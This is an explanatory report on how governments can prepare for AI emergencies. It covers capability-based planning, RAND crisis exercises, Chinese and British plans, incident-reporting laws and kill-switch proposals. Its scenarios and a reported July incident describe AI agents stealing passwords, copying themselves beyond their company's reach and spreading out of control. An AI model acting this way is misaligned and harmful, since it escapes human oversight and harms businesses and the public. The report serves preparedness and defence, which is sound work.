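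I think Anthropic's argument about competition is a fair reason for one company to avoid an unconditional promise, but it is an even better reason for governments to set the thresholds and enforce them. Governments would then need the staff, legal powers and equipment to act when a model crossed a threshold.

### Planning from capabilities

Capability-based planning is a way to work out what those are. Planners decide what an institution must be able to do across many scenarios, rather than planning only for the most likely one. Defence ministries have used it for decades. In August 2026, a small team tried it on AI emergencies. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes the pilot, which builds on robust decision making.

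The team began with four kinds of threat: people losing control of AI, someone using AI to seize power, AI-assisted biological attacks, and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each, they chose three yes-or-no questions and looked for a scenario to fit every combination of answers, eight per threat and 32 in all. For cyberattacks, they asked whether someone intended the harm, whether only a few people had access to the AI, and whether it acted without human approval. The finished library has 28 or 29 scenarios (the paper gives both numbers).

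The fixed axes were meant to avoid a bias in earlier planning. American officials once used 15 national scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism, to work out what emergency services needed. With fixed axes, planners at least have to look for scenarios they wouldn't have thought of first.

Mengesha and colleagues then listed 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target. One is to contain and cut off (the action) AI systems already in use (the target). For each capability in each scenario, an assessor answers yes or no on whether the scenario calls for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. The assessor also scores the capability's effectiveness and side effects, each from 1 to 3.

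### One capability worked through

In an invented scenario, a company sells an AI agent to thousands of businesses on Monday. On Tuesday the agents start copying passwords, but nobody notices. On Thursday two banks report thefts, and officials trace them to the agent. By Saturday the agents have copied themselves to rented computers that the company can't reach.

The assessor first decides when a government would cut the agents off. On Monday there is no need to, and on Tuesday there is a need but nobody knows about it. Thursday is the first day when the need exists, a well-meaning government would know about it and agree to act, and the cutoff would reach its target.

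The assessor then rates the measure as if the government used it on Thursday. Effectiveness gets a 3, because cutting off the agents would end the thefts. The response would fail without the measure, because nothing else would stop all the agents before they spread. Side effects get a 2, because hospitals that use the agent would have to postpone some treatment, though the harm wouldn't last for years. The assessor then asks whether a government could improvise the measure by Friday, before it loses most of its effect. If officials would need five days to get a court order, they couldn't, so the government needs the legal power beforehand.

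Decision rules turn these ratings into priorities. The table applies the five rules from the pilot to the invented case, which is a national emergency rather than a threat to humanity's survival.

| Rule | What the capability must do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Help at least partly, without severe side effects | Pass |
| Decisive only | Change the course of the crisis, without severe side effects | Pass |
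| Do no harm | Help at least partly, at only financial and operational cost | Fail |
| Load-bearing | Help at least partly and have no substitute | Pass |
| Worst case | Be load-bearing in a scenario that threatens humanity's survival | Fail |

The assessor repeats this for every scenario, and the capability's priority under each rule is the share of scenarios in which it passes. In the pilot, cutting off AI systems already in use passed the decisive-only rule in 32% of scenarios (about nine of 28), more than any other capability. Mobilising government institutions passed it in only 4% (about one scenario), although it ranked at or near the top under most other rules. A government therefore often needs to get its agencies working together, but this rarely ends the crisis.

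### What the pilot found

The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and at most two people rated each one. They judged that governments would generally need to prepare 12 of the 13 in advance. The need was greatest for loss of control and seizures of power, because governments can adapt some existing institutions to biological and cyber emergencies.

In some loss-of-control scenarios, the response needed 12 of the 13 capabilities and would fail if any one of them was missing. If each of the 12 independently had a 90% chance of working, all 12 would work only about 28% of the time (0.9^12). Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government with only some of the capabilities may in effect have none.

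That conclusion is probably too strong. The raters could count a capability as essential because other measures depended on it, so a single weakness could add several capabilities to the total. Real responses can also partly succeed. If a government cut off half the agents in the invented scenario, it wouldn't solve the problem, but fewer people would lose their passwords.

The team also found that most of the decision rules ranked the capabilities in nearly the same order. If that finding holds, officials could start preparing before they agree on how much risk to accept. But four of the five rules require a capability to help at least partly, so some agreement among them was likely. The decisive-only rule, which requires the top score for effectiveness, produced a different ranking.

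Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their assessment is preliminary. No government has faced most of these emergencies, so the ratings are informed guesses. A full assessment would cover 1,820 pairs of capabilities and scenarios (65 × 28), and they wanted several experts to rate each pair. Their method identifies the capabilities a government would need, but not which ones a particular government already has or when it should start building the others.

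### Whether choosing scenarios brings prediction back

Planners who give every scenario equal weight avoid estimating probabilities, but their choice of scenarios still affects how much each kind of threat counts. Suppose a capability helps in all seven loss-of-control scenarios in a library of 28 and in none of the others. It scores 25%. If the planners add seven more loss-of-control scenarios where it helps, the score rises to 40% (14 of 35), although nobody has learned anything about the danger. The fixed axes limit this problem within each kind of threat, but someone still has to choose the threats and the axes.

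The library also leans towards rapid and dangerous change. When two scenarios fitted the same combination of answers, the team picked the more severe one. They compared the library with five possible worlds of 2030 that the British government had described. Every scenario fitted at least two of those worlds, but most didn't fit the one in which AI progresses slowly, so an official who expects slow progress has a reason to doubt the list.

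Even so, the method needs much less foresight than forecasting a particular emergency. The July attack on Hugging Face fits one of the cyber combinations because nobody at OpenAI intended it, few people had access to the research model, and the agents acted without approval. A planner working from that combination could have seen the need to detect and shut down escaped agents without having to imagine their message board or their mistake about the scoring program. The method would work less well for a threat that fits none of the four kinds.

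### Government plans

In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a report on preparing for AI security incidents. The next month RAND published an outline of a response plan for loss of control over AI. Mengesha and colleagues argue that both of these earlier reports cover one kind of emergency in depth and leave out the others. But an institution with a good plan for one kind of emergency is still better off than one with a long list of possible emergencies and no plan, so the narrow and broad approaches complement each other.

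In March 2026 Chatham House, another British think tank, looked at how countries might work together in an AI crisis. It examined the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and COVID-19, and found that in each case people built the networks they needed only after the crisis had begun. The volunteers in Epidemic Forecasting had the same problem. As cheap remedies, Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking which contacts officials already have with AI companies and allied regulators.

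Britain has a system for capability-based planning but hasn't fully applied it to AI. Its 2026 National Capabilities Assessment covered all 23 of the country's emergency response capabilities, and for the first time a separate team tried to find weaknesses in the results. But Britain lacks a set of AI scenarios, and no department has clear responsibility for working out what an AI emergency would require. The national risk register classifies AI as a chronic risk, one that builds up over time, rather than as a possible sudden emergency, and COVID-19 showed that such classifications can matter a great deal.

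China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security among the risks to monitor and prevent, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes guidelines that a national standards committee issued in September 2025 for companies offering generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and set out what companies should do in the preparation, monitoring, response and recovery phases.

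The Chinese system gives companies a more definite procedure than the British one, but Zhang and colleagues find that its rules deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security failures. The researchers want regulators to require if-then policies and tests for catastrophic risks. A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI already uses a form of if-then policy, with "yellow lines" that call for more protection and "red lines" that can halt development or release. The yellow lines are meant to give developers time to prepare before a model becomes too dangerous.

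### Exercises with officials and analysts

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations of AI crises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour runs of one scenario, beginning in spring 2025. The players played senior American officials advising the president. Seventeen of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and 11 of them were in the same run. Most of the others were analysts from RAND or similar organisations.

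The exercise opens with a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and power and water systems that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are now spreading around the world.

The players struggled most with not knowing who was behind the attack. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan, but if it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down computer networks. They couldn't easily do both. Some measures made sense in either case, such as strengthening the defences of power and water systems and isolating data centres the attackers might have reached.

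The players also wanted to shut down only the most dangerous machines, but didn't know which those were or whether the government could do it. The government would need help from the companies, some of them foreign, that made and ran the machines. The players concluded that the United States had no plan for responding to such an attack and lacked the means to carry out a plan if it had one.

These exercises reveal questions better than they measure preparedness. The organisers had decided that a rogue AI would spread worldwide, so the players were bound to find existing defences inadequate. Nobody tried to switch off a real machine or phone a real company. But the exercises did correctly show that attribution would be difficult, as Hugging Face discovered in July 2026.

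Similar problems arose in other exercises. RAND's *Infinite Potential* also includes seven games, held between June 2025 and April 2026, in which China exploits American anger about AI. The players, who were former officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers, struggled to tell protest from foreign interference in time to respond. They also found that state officials might have to act first, without clear communication with the federal government. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten *Infinite Potential* exercises, with 119 participants, about the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a full-day exercise that the Canadian government's Privy Council Office co-hosted in spring 2025.

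Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), a repost of an Axios report from October, describes executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies planning for the political reaction to a disaster, most likely a cyberattack on banks, the internet, power or water. OpenAI confirmed that it holds preparedness exercises but said it doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment. The planning reportedly focuses on educating members of Congress, because the companies want to influence the laws that would follow a disaster. Lobbying plans won't help anyone stop a rogue model, though the companies may also rehearse how to do that.

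Little public evidence shows that these exercises have changed anything. RAND's games about China produced recommendations, such as naming clear leaders and building ways to identify attackers quickly. Players had asked for faster attribution in spring 2025, and players in the later games still found it too slow. That doesn't prove officials ignored the first result, since the scenarios differed and a government might keep its improvements secret. A better test would be to rerun the same exercise a year later, using only the legal powers, staff and equipment the government had by then.

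### What exists and what people have only proposed

The table separates the measures that governments already have from those that planners and players asked for.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Chinese security assessments before the release of public AI services | In force since August 2023 |
| Chinese emergency guidelines for generative AI | Issued in September 2025 |
| California's duty to publish a safety framework and report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
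| European deadlines of two to five days for reporting the most serious incidents | In a voluntary code that companies can use to show they obey EU law |
| New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents | Law passed, applies from January 2027 |
| Lead institution for each kind of AI crisis | Proposed |
| Rapid government analysis of rogue AI agents | Proposed |
| Coordinated shutdown of selected machines | Proposed |
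| Compulsory "kill switch" for advanced AI | Proposed in the US Congress |

Most of the new duties in Europe and the United States require companies to tell a government about an incident after it happens. California sets a 24-hour deadline when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. That is quick for a law but slow compared with how fast OpenAI's agents moved in July. A report within a day could still help officials warn other companies if the office receiving it has staff who understand it and the power to act.

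A kill switch would let someone turn off AI systems, and the idea has some support from both parties and from the industry. Experts quoted by Axios doubt that anyone could turn off all AI systems, particularly since people can download many models and run them on their own computers. Some players in RAND's first exercises thought the switches would have to be physical parts of the machines, because an attacker who controlled the software could disable a software switch. They also worried about civil rights and about how many companies would have to cooperate.

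The players were also unsure how much damage their own emergency measures would do. A minister who doesn't know whether hospitals can manage without the internet will hesitate to disconnect it, and may wait for proof that arrives too late. Backup power, stocks of medicine and communications that work without the main network would make that decision easier. They would also help in a flood or an ordinary cyberattack, so a government can justify buying them without agreeing on how likely a rogue AI is.
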